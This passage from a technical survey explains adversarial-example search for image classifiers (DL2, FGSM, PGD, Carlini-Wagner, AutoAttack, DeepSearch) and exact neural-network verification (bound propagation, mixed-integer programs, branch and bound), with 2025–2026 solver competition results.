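$$\tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\left(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\right).$$

As $p$ grows, these approach the larger and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Combining a value with itself shifts it by only $\log 2 / p$. Every part still affects the result.

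This smoothness is a drawback for search, because a value of zero or less is guaranteed to mean "true" only in the limit of infinite $p$. With $p = 1$, two violated conditions with values of 0.1 each combine under "or" to about −0.59, which wrongly indicates that at least one of them holds. A program using these formulas would have to check the original conditions separately, whereas a DL2 loss of zero proves that they hold, rounding errors aside.

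DL2's loss has been criticised for vanishing gradients because it goes flat as soon as an image meets a condition. This is a problem in training if the attack looks for a violation by trying to increase the loss of a condition that currently holds, because it starts where the gradient is zero. Fischer and colleagues avoid this in their training method by minimising the loss of the negated condition. An adversarial query already describes the failure to look for, so its loss is positive until the search succeeds, and it doesn't matter if the loss is flat after that.

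The flat region around the two-pixel seed has a different cause. The network's own output doesn't respond to small changes there, so the new formulas would also have a zero gradient at that point. Flinkow and colleagues report better results for networks trained with their logic but say they can't fully explain them. They also don't test the kind of search for a single image that DL2 performs.

### Why a timeout doesn't show that no example exists

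When DL2 runs out of time, L-BFGS-B has failed to reach a loss of zero from the starting points it tried. By the first theorem, no example exists if the lowest loss anywhere in the allowed region is above zero. But L-BFGS-B uses only the loss and its gradient at the images it visits, and these don't show whether a point where it gets stuck has the lowest loss in the whole region or only in the immediate neighbourhood.

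The size of the remaining loss also doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists. At radius 0.15, the lowest possible loss for the two-pixel classifier is 0.05, and there is no adversarial example. At radius 0.2, the search from (0.55, 0.5) also stops at 0.05, although the box contains two groups of adversarial examples.

Fischer and colleagues say they don't know whether their unsolved queries have solutions. These include the nine failed ImageNet queries that required only a wrong label and a norm limit. Solutions to those nine may well have existed, because the networks weren't trained to resist adversarial changes. The search might have found them with more time, more restarts or a loss without the 150,528 distance terms.

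## Searching with projected gradient attacks

DL2's search may move the image beyond the permitted distance and relies on the loss to bring it back. A projected gradient attack instead enforces the limit after every step by changing any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value, so its loss measures only how far the image is from getting a wrong label.

### One step along the signs

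The simplest attack of this kind takes a single step. Let $\ell$ be the loss, $a$ the seed and $d$ a small change to it. Close to the seed, the loss is nearly linear:

$$\ell(a + d) \approx \ell(a) + \sum_j g_j d_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for pixel value $j$, the rate at which the loss rises with that value. Each term of the sum involves one pixel value, and the infinity norm limits each value separately, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. If $g_j$ is positive, the best change is $-\varepsilon$, and if it is negative, the best change is $+\varepsilon$. Together these changes give

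$$x = a - \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla \ell(a)).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Papers usually write it with a plus sign because their version raises the classifier's training loss for the correct label rather than lowering a loss for a wrong label.

The formula helps explain why tiny changes can fool a network. Suppose raising or lowering any one pixel value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by one level changes the loss by 0.001. Changing one value by 4 levels can then lower the loss by 0.004, but changing all 3,072 values by 4 levels, each in the direction that lowers the loss, lowers it by about 12.

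The linear approximation gets worse farther from the seed, so a single long step often misses. Carlini and Wagner tried to get CIFAR-10 images classified as randomly chosen wrong classes, and let FGSM use whatever radius worked. It succeeded for 51% of the images, at an average distance of 0.029 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attack that took many small sign steps succeeded every time, at an average distance of 0.014.

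### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the many-step version the standard attack. PGD, short for projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Pick a random image in the box around the seed.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
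3. Clip each value to between $a_j - \varepsilon$ and $a_j + \varepsilon$.
4. Clip each value to the pixel range.
5. Stop if the image satisfies the query. Otherwise go back to step 2, and start again from a new random image once the allotted steps run out.

Steps 3 and 4 are the projection, which replaces an image outside the permitted region with the nearest one inside it. Clipping is enough to find that image because the region is a box.

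In the two-pixel classifier, class A always scores 0.25 and class B has to beat it. At radius 0.2, the first pixel may range from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second from 0.3 to 0.7. A run with $\alpha = 0.05$ that happens to start at (0.45, 0.65) goes like this:

| Step | After the signed step | After clipping | Score of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.45, 0.65) | 0.10 | A |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.70) | (0.50, 0.70) | 0.20 | A |
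| 2 | (0.55, 0.75) | (0.55, 0.70) | 0.25 | Tie |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.75) | (0.60, 0.70) | 0.30 | B |

Random starts matter because the loss may have many low points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at images far apart from one another, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much better solutions might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks they trained to resist PGD. Later attacks lowered the measured accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network by only about three percentage points, far less than for many other defended networks.

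### Masks, per-pixel limits and linked pixels

A projected gradient attack can handle masks and limits scaled to local variation by changing only the ends of the clipping intervals, because the permitted region is still a box. With scaled limits, each pixel's step size should be proportional to the length of its interval. Otherwise, pixels in flat regions, where the intervals are short, will jump from one end to the other.

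If the query limits only the number of changed pixels, the attack must also choose which pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner start by letting every pixel change and find an adversarial example under the Euclidean norm. They multiply each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that change contributed, stop changing the pixel that contributed least, and search again from the previous solution, repeating until the search fails. For random target classes on MNIST, their attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for JSMA, which starts with no pixels allowed to change and adds them.

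Conditions that link pixels are harder to enforce. Suppose the two pixels in the example may differ by at most 0.2. The image (0.6, 0.3) lies inside the box but violates this condition, and clipping each value separately can't repair it. The nearest permitted image is (0.55, 0.35), which moves both pixels by 0.05. This correction is easy to calculate when there is only one such condition. But an MNIST digit has 1,512 pairs of neighbouring pixels, and correcting one pair can break the condition for the next, so an exact projection requires solving an optimisation problem after every gradient step.

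The usual solution is to add a penalty for violations to the loss. The two terms are then hard to balance, as in DL2, and the attack must check the linked conditions before accepting an image. For a uniform change in brightness or contrast, it is simpler to search over the one number that controls the change and clip that number.

### The Carlini-Wagner loss

PGD needs a loss that falls as the image approaches a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates, and the one they found most effective for a target class $t$ is

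$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\Big),$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits. It measures how far the target class is behind the highest other class, and it reaches zero when the target draws level.

DL2's loss for the same condition is very similar, but it adds up the gaps to all classes ahead of the target, whereas the Carlini-Wagner loss uses only the largest gap. With logits of 2.0 for deer, 2.1 for truck and 3.0 for horse, both losses for "truck" are 0.9. If deer's logit rises to 2.5, DL2's loss becomes 1.3 and the Carlini-Wagner loss stays at 0.9. Apart from DL2's penalty for ties, both losses are zero for the same images, and with only two classes they are identical.

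Carlini and Wagner's attack and DL2 also handle distance similarly. Carlini and Wagner first tried adding the infinity norm to the loss, but the search got stuck switching between pixels because the norm penalises only the largest change. They replaced it with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$, much as DL2 splits the norm into one condition per pixel value. Their attack lowers $\tau$ by 10% after each success to search for the smallest radius at which it succeeds, whereas PGD uses a fixed radius.

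On MNIST with random targets, the attack succeeded in all 1,000 tests with the loss above, which uses logits. When the same formula used probabilities instead, the attack succeeded in only 44% to 74% of tests, depending on how it enforced the pixel range.

Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of keeping pixel values in the valid range. The first was to clip the image after each step, as PGD does. The second was to clip the image only when computing the loss. This can leave the search stuck, because once a stored value is far above the maximum, small changes to it have no effect and its gradient is zero. The third was to write each pixel value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every $w$, and search over $w$. With the logit loss, clipping after each step and using the tanh formula gave adversarial examples of almost the same quality.

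### How a gradient search fails

At the two-pixel seed the gradient is zero, so FGSM returns the seed unchanged. PGD starts elsewhere, and its prospects depend entirely on which ReLU units are active at the starting point:

| Active units at the start | Share of the box | Signs of the steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/16 | (0, 0) | Never moves |
| One | 7/16 | (+, +) or (+, −) | Reaches a corner where B scores 0.3 |
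| Both | 1/16 | (+, 0) | Stalls at $x_1 = 0.6$, where B scores 0.2 |

The shares are the same as for DL2's loss, so the chance that ten random starts all fail is again $(9/16)^{10}$, or about 0.3%. Using smaller steps or more steps would not change this chance.

*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes both kinds of failure for an idealised, continuously moving attack. The attack stops wherever the gradient is zero, even if the point is not a local optimum. It also stops at the edge of the permitted region if the gradient points straight outwards, as it does at $x_1 = 0.6$.

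In large networks, zero gradients often come from the softmax. The most common loss in attacks is the cross-entropy, the training loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. The attacker tries to raise it. Its gradient is

$$-(1 - p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $1 - p_y$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. PGD can still use a tiny gradient because it takes the sign. But if the correct logit exceeds the next largest by 110, these values all round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow.

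Multiplying all the logits by 100 produces this effect without changing any labels. A defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, accidentally did something similar. Carlini and Wagner found that it had raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. Their own attacks, which use the logits, succeeded against it on every image they tried.

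Poor choices of step size and number of steps cause more ordinary failures. Five steps of 1/255 from the seed can't reach the edge of a box with radius 8/255. Steps that are too long jump back and forth over a narrow region of adversarial images. The loss then levels off, which is easy to mistake for evidence that no better image exists.

Nonzero gradients can also be misleading. One defence replaces the ReLU with k-winners-take-all, a function that keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which outputs are kept and make the logits jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the logits a short step away. Other defences include a step that has no useful gradient or that adds random noise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes standard ways to attack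 both. The attacker can compute the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the step with no useful gradient, or average the gradients from several runs when the step adds noise.

### AutoAttack and the lesson of 2020

By 2020, researchers had published many defences that seemed robust because they had been tested with weak attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

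Two of the four use Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole box, and checks progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, Auto-PGD halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check.

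One of these two attacks uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its untargeted form, the attacker tries to raise

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both differences by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so a defence can't hide its gradients that way. AutoAttack runs a targeted version of this loss against nine wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeting brought the accuracy under attack down from 48.4% to 35.9%.

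Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, while Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the network's scores, without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Across 43 networks trained for infinity-norm robustness, changing the loss reduced accuracy more than changing the step rule. The best version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy and 50.5% with the new loss. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%. The averages hide some extreme cases, including three CIFAR-10 networks tested at a radius of about 8/255. The numbers are accuracies under attack, so lower means a stronger attack.

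| Network | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD by Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Gradients vanish with cross-entropy | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

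In the second row, using only the cross-entropy would have made the network look almost immune, since its accuracy on unchanged images is 81.3%. In the third row, FAB found no adversarial changes, while the attack without gradients was by far the most effective single attack. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks in the study, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

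Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and work by Tramèr and colleagues in the same year explains why passing it isn't enough. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, even though nearly all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for one particular defence. The successful attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. No single strategy worked against every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

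A recurring fault was that the loss did not measure whether the attack had succeeded, so even a perfect optimiser might have returned an image that was still classified correctly. DL2's loss avoids this fault because it is zero only when the query's conditions hold, but it does not help against a defence that makes gradients useless.

### Current attack benchmarks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, it recorded the smallest adversarial change that any attack found. An attack scores 100 if it always matches this change. For attacks with a fixed radius, such as PGD, it searched for the smallest radius at which each one succeeded.

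Under the infinity norm, a targeted version of Auto-PGD ranked first, reaching 97.6 on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 on ImageNet. Single-step FGSM reached only 62.9 on CIFAR-10. None of the top-ranked attacks under any norm used a fixed step size, which supports Croce and Hein's diagnosis. No attack reached 100, so combining several still helps.

The implementation mattered about as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5 with its original code and 77.5 in the ART library. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1 and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the logit ratio. A description of an Auto-PGD test is therefore incomplete unless it includes the library and the loss.

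RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended networks, still relies on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks there at an infinity-norm radius of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet networks at 4/255. On many of these, plain PGD gives accuracies that are fairly close to AutoAttack's but consistently higher. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. For eleven of the networks, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. One network had 48.4% accuracy under PGD and another had 46.0%, but their order reversed under AutoAttack, with 42.4% for the first and 43.1% for the second.

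AutoAttack is no longer the strongest option. Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks from a large pool, adding at each stage whichever attack gained the most per forward or backward pass. For the infinity norm, their sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defended networks that they had not used to select the attacks. They also found that ranking networks at a single radius is fragile. When they varied the radius, all ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under the infinity norm. They define a perfect attack by the best results from their own pool, so the true smallest changes may be smaller.

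Misleading gradients also remain a problem. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises two findings from 2025. TRADES, a widely used method for training robust networks, can hide useful gradients under certain training settings. Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, lose most of their apparent robustness once the attacker computes the gradients through the generator correctly. Talluri also mentions an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It treats the two logits in the loss separately, because the gradient of one can outweigh that of the other. This is a second-hand account, but it agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 finding that a standard set of attacks can miss a weakness that a tailored attack finds.

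### Searching with the outputs alone

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still use the idea behind the sign attack. If the loss were linear, its minimum over the box would lie at a corner, with every pixel value at one end of its interval. DeepSearch, by Zhang and colleagues, finds the better end by trying both and comparing the network's scores. Since real networks aren't linear, it repeats the procedure from the resulting image.

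Testing every pixel value separately takes thousands of model calls, so DeepSearch changes square blocks of neighbouring pixels together and splits them into smaller blocks if it finds nothing. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255, it found adversarial examples for all 1,000 test images. Starting with 4 × 4 blocks cut the average number of calls from 462 to 247. After finding an adversarial example, DeepSearch shrinks the box as far as that example allows and searches again.

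The attack succeeded on 47.7% of correctly classified images against the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. AutoAttack's success rate on what appears to be the same network works out at about 49.5%, so the lack of gradients lowered the success rate very little there.

On the two-pixel classifier, DeepSearch's procedure succeeds from the seed, where gradient attacks can't move. It tries the first pixel at 0.6 and at 0.2, which gives B scores of 0.2 and 0, and chooses 0.6. It then tries the second pixel at 0.7 and at 0.3, with the first back at 0.4. Both give B a score of 0.1, and DeepSearch's rule for ties selects 0.7, though 0.3 would also have worked. The model labels the combined image, (0.6, 0.7), as B on the fifth call.

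## Searching with exact solvers

At radius 0.15, every attack on the two-pixel classifier fails, but only an exact solver can prove that the box contains no adversarial example. The solver computes score limits that hold for the whole box. If the wrong label's score can't exceed the correct label's even at its limit, the box contains no adversarial example.

### Limits for the whole box

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest limits by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. In the two-pixel classifier, class B scores $h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At radius 0.15, $x_1$ ranges from 0.25 to 0.55 and $x_2$ from 0.35 to 0.65. The input to $h_1$ is at most 0.55 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.2, and the input to $h_2$ is at most 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.2, so B scores at most 0.4.

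B needs more than 0.25 to win, so this limit does not show whether B can win. The limit is too high because $h_1$ reaches 0.2 only when $x_2$ is 0.65, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is 0.35. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent even though both depend on the same pixel, and in a deep network such errors grow from layer to layer.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared pixels by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Both ReLUs here receive an input $z$ between −0.4 and 0.2, and over that range their output never exceeds $(z + 0.4)/3$, the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Adding the two lines gives

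$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \frac{(x_1 + x_2 - 1 + 0.4) + (x_1 - x_2 + 0.4)}{3} \;=\; \frac{2x_1 - 0.2}{3} \;\le\; 0.3.$$

The second pixel cancels out and the limit drops from 0.4 to 0.3, which is still too high for a proof.

### One binary variable per ReLU

To get an exact answer, the solver has to treat the two pieces of each ReLU as separate cases. A mixed-integer program does this with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU has input $z$ and output $r$, and the solver knows that $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. With a binary variable $a$, the ReLU becomes

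$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le u\,a, \qquad r \le z - l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth conditions force $r = z$, and the first then requires $z \ge 0$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $r = 0$, and the second requires $z \le 0$. Every condition is linear except the restriction on $a$. The complete program consists of these conditions for each ReLU, the weighted sums of each layer, the limits on the pixel values and the condition on the label.

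The bounds $l$ and $u$ on a ReLU's input determine whether it needs a binary variable. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU copies its input, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero, so neither case needs one. For the remaining ReLUs, tighter bounds give better limits when the solver temporarily lets $a$ take any value from 0 to 1. In the two-pixel example, that relaxation gives $r \le 0.2a$ and $r \le z + 0.4 - 0.4a$. Adding twice the first inequality to the second yields $r \le (z + 0.4)/3$, the same line as before.

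### Branch and bound

Most modern solvers combine such limits with case splitting, a method called branch and bound. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. For one wrong label, it works like this:

1. Compute an upper limit on the wrong label's margin, its score minus the seed label's score, over all the images still under consideration.
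2. If the limit shows that the wrong label can't win, discard these images.
3. If the computation turns up an actual image with the wrong label, stop and report "satisfiable".
4. Otherwise split the problem in two and return to step 1 for each part. The solver can fix a ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other, or cut one pixel's interval in two.

If the solver discards every part, the query is unsatisfiable. Here is the proof for the two-pixel classifier at radius 0.15, using the linear limits:

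| Case | Highest score B could reach | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 0.3 | Split on $h_1$ |
| $h_1$ inactive | 0.2 | Discard |
| $h_1$ active | 0.3 | Split on $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | 0.2 | Discard |
| Both active | 0.1 | Discard |

The three discarded cases cover the whole box, and B stays below 0.25 in all of them, so no image within 0.15 of the seed gets the label B.

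At radius 0.2, the case with $h_1$ active and $h_2$ inactive allows a score of 0.3. All the ReLUs are fixed there, so the limit is exact, and the earlier adversarial example, (0.6, 0.7), reaches it. A network with $n$ undecided ReLUs has at most $2^n$ fully fixed cases, so the search always finishes in principle, but $2^n$ can be far too many to check.

Each refinement extends the range of radii for which the solver can prove that the label stays the same:

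| Method | Largest radius it can prove |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.1125 |
| Linear limits without splitting | 0.133 |
| Branch and bound | 0.175 |

Between 0.1125 and the true threshold of 0.175, the classifier is robust but interval arithmetic can't prove it, so we can conclude little about the classifier when a method without splitting fails to prove robustness.

The choice of split also matters. Cutting the interval of $x_2$ at 0.5 finishes the proof at radius 0.15 in one step, even with interval arithmetic, because B can reach at most 0.25 in each half, which is only a tie. Cutting $x_1$ at 0.4 is much less useful because the upper half still has a limit of 0.4.

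Splitting pixel intervals works well when a network has few inputs, but splitting every interval of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, a solver from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

The strongest current solver, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics card. It tightens these bounds by adjusting the enclosing lines with gradient steps, and it incorporates the conditions from earlier ReLU splits. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that remove impossible combinations without excluding any real image.

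### What NP-completeness implies

Some of the earliest exact methods came from logic. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues reduced the possible changes in an image's neighbourhood to a finite set, then searched that set with a satisfiability solver. The following year, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs. They also proved that answering queries about ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method answers every such query in polynomial time.

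The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a query about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$b_1$ or $b_2$ or not $b_3$", and the task is to make all of them true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 0 and $b_3$ is 1. In that case $\text{ReLU}(b_3 - b_1 - b_2)$ equals 1, and otherwise it equals 0, so one ReLU can check one clause. The query must also rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. It does this by requiring $b - \text{ReLU}(2b - 1)$ to be zero for each input $b$, because between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends. A query that requires all these quantities to be zero has a solution exactly when the formula does.

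NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks one could build and doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to check.

Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be easy to solve. The 2026 solver competition included 100 of them, built from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. The competition also reused 186 queries about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Early solvers took from seconds to days on these queries and didn't finish some of them. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

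### The nearest changes of a handwritten seven

MIPVerify translates an image query into a mixed-integer program and passes it to a general-purpose solver. It can search for the nearest adversarial example instead of checking whether one exists within a given radius. Its example notebook does this for a handwritten seven from MNIST and a small network with 60 binary variables. Distances are infinity norms on the 0-to-1 scale.

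| Wrong label allowed | Distance to the nearest image | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.104 | 532 s |
| 9 | 0.046 | 45 s |
| 8 or 9 | 0.046 | 24 s |
| Any except 7 | 0.046 | 102 s |

The nearest wrong label for the seven is "9", which takes a change of almost 12 levels out of 255. No real-valued image closer than that is mislabeled. Getting the label "8" takes more than twice that distance.

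Allowing both labels was faster than asking for either one alone, probably because once the solver has found a nearby "9", it can ignore every "8" that is farther away. These are single runs on one image, so the times are only a rough guide. The programming language numbers items from 1, so target 10 in the code means the digit nine.

The solver's log from another run for "9" shows how the search closes in on the answer from both sides:

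| Time | Nearest "9" found so far | Distance below which none exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.0711 | 0 |
| 12 s | 0.0540 | 0 |
| 31 s | 0.0503 | 0.0220 |
| 38 s | 0.0461 | 0.0325 |
| 50 s | 0.0461 | 0.0395 |
| 52 s | 0.0461 | 0.0461 |

The solver found the nearest image after 38 seconds and spent the remaining 14 proving that nothing closer exists. Stopping after 31 seconds would still have shown that the distance to the nearest "9" is between 0.0220 and 0.0503. The whole run examined 3,276 cases, although 60 binary variables allow about $10^{18}$ combinations.

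That run used interval arithmetic to compute the bounds $l$ and $u$ for each ReLU. When MIPVerify computed them with linear programs instead, the solver needed 2,020 cases and 43 seconds. MIPVerify can also compute the bounds with small mixed-integer programs, which usually shortens the main search further, but according to the notebook it didn't here.

Limiting the radius in advance makes the problem easier, because a smaller box gives tighter bounds. Finding the nearest "9" took 47 seconds in total without a limit and 14 seconds with a limit of 0.05. With a limit of 0.03, MIPVerify needed less than a second to establish that no such image exists. The solver then returns "infeasible or unbounded", which here means "unsatisfiable", because a distance can't fall below zero and so the problem can't be unbounded.

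The choice of norm also affects the solving time. Minimising the Euclidean norm for the same target took 815 seconds, because squaring the changes makes the problem quadratic.

### Finding the smallest radius by repeated queries

Solvers that can only test a fixed radius use binary search to find the smallest radius that contains an adversarial image. For the two-pixel classifier, the query is unsatisfiable at 0.15 and satisfiable at 0.2, so the next radius to try is 0.175. The query is unsatisfiable there and satisfiable at 0.1875, which leaves an interval from 0.175 to 0.1875. Each query halves the interval, so narrowing it from a width of 1 to less than 0.001 takes ten queries. A satisfiable answer can reduce that number, because the image found may be closer than the radius tested, and its distance then becomes the new upper limit.

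These queries concern the same network and the same seed, yet solvers normally start each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that the solver has already ruled out. At radius 0.2, for example, B can't exceed 0.2 in the two-pixel classifier when both ReLUs are active, and the same must hold in every smaller box. When the solver later tries radius 0.15 and fixes $h_1$ as active, it can immediately infer that $h_2$ must be inactive in any adversarial example.

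Conflicts carry over only from larger radii to smaller ones. For example, the solver can rule out the case in which only $h_1$ is active at radius 0.15, but at radius 0.2 that case contains an adversarial example. Binary search both raises and lowers the radius, so each query reuses conflicts only from earlier queries with a larger radius.

Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to the solver Marabou and tried to find the smallest radius, to within 0.001, for each of 1,000 MNIST digits. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of digits solved from 160 to 185. Still, more than 800 digits remained unsolved, even though the network is small and fully connected.

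The gain depends on how closely the queries are related. For a spacecraft docking system, where the solver repeatedly split input intervals in two, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Elsaleh and colleagues also tried the method on finding a set of pixels that is enough to determine a traffic sign's label. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. For those 70, the average explanation shrank only slightly, from 848.5 to 844.2 features, but the solver reached small explanations sooner.

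### What current solvers can handle

The yearly solver competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on cloud computers of equal cost with a time limit for each query. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first in 2025, solving 2,575 queries in the main track with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 solved queries, and PyRAT third with 2,092.

In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won again, on a larger set of 3,373 queries:

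| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |

Vibecheck was a new solver that two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write over two months. It combines most of the known methods, including linear limits, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a graphics card. Stony Brook's older solver, nnenum, finished eleventh.

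The winner's overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to image queries, because almost a third of the queries concern sentence classifiers with only 30 input values. The next table gives the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN on seven benchmarks for image classifiers. All were also part of the 2025 competition except the networks with certified training, a method that makes robustness easier to prove.

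| Networks and images | Parameters | Radius, 0 to 255 | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | – | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | – | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.6–1.1 million | – | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 1 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
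| Certified training, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | – | 1, 2 or 8 | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | – | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A dash means the competition's description gives no figure. The limits of 30, 360 and 1,200 seconds are averages calculated from the total time allowed. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these queries overall.

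How hard a network is to check depends on more than its size. The solver proved all 18 queries for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 unsolved for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG16 queries are much easier than expected for a network that large because they let only one pixel change. The transformers contain products and softmax steps, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign queries, which involve binarised networks with a sign function that jumps between −1 and +1.

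The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but a false proof would rarely be detected, because the benchmark's makers had removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

The share of proofs in the table doesn't apply to ordinary test images. For the residual networks and transformers, the makers also removed images that simple linear limits could prove robust. This explains why SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then computes linear limits without splitting, proved none of the CIFAR-100 queries. On the fully connected networks it proved 21, only four fewer than α,β-CROWN, so splitting added little there within the short time limit.

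Results on complete test sets are more informative. Before the 2026 competition, the certified-training benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The percentages are out of all 10,000 images.

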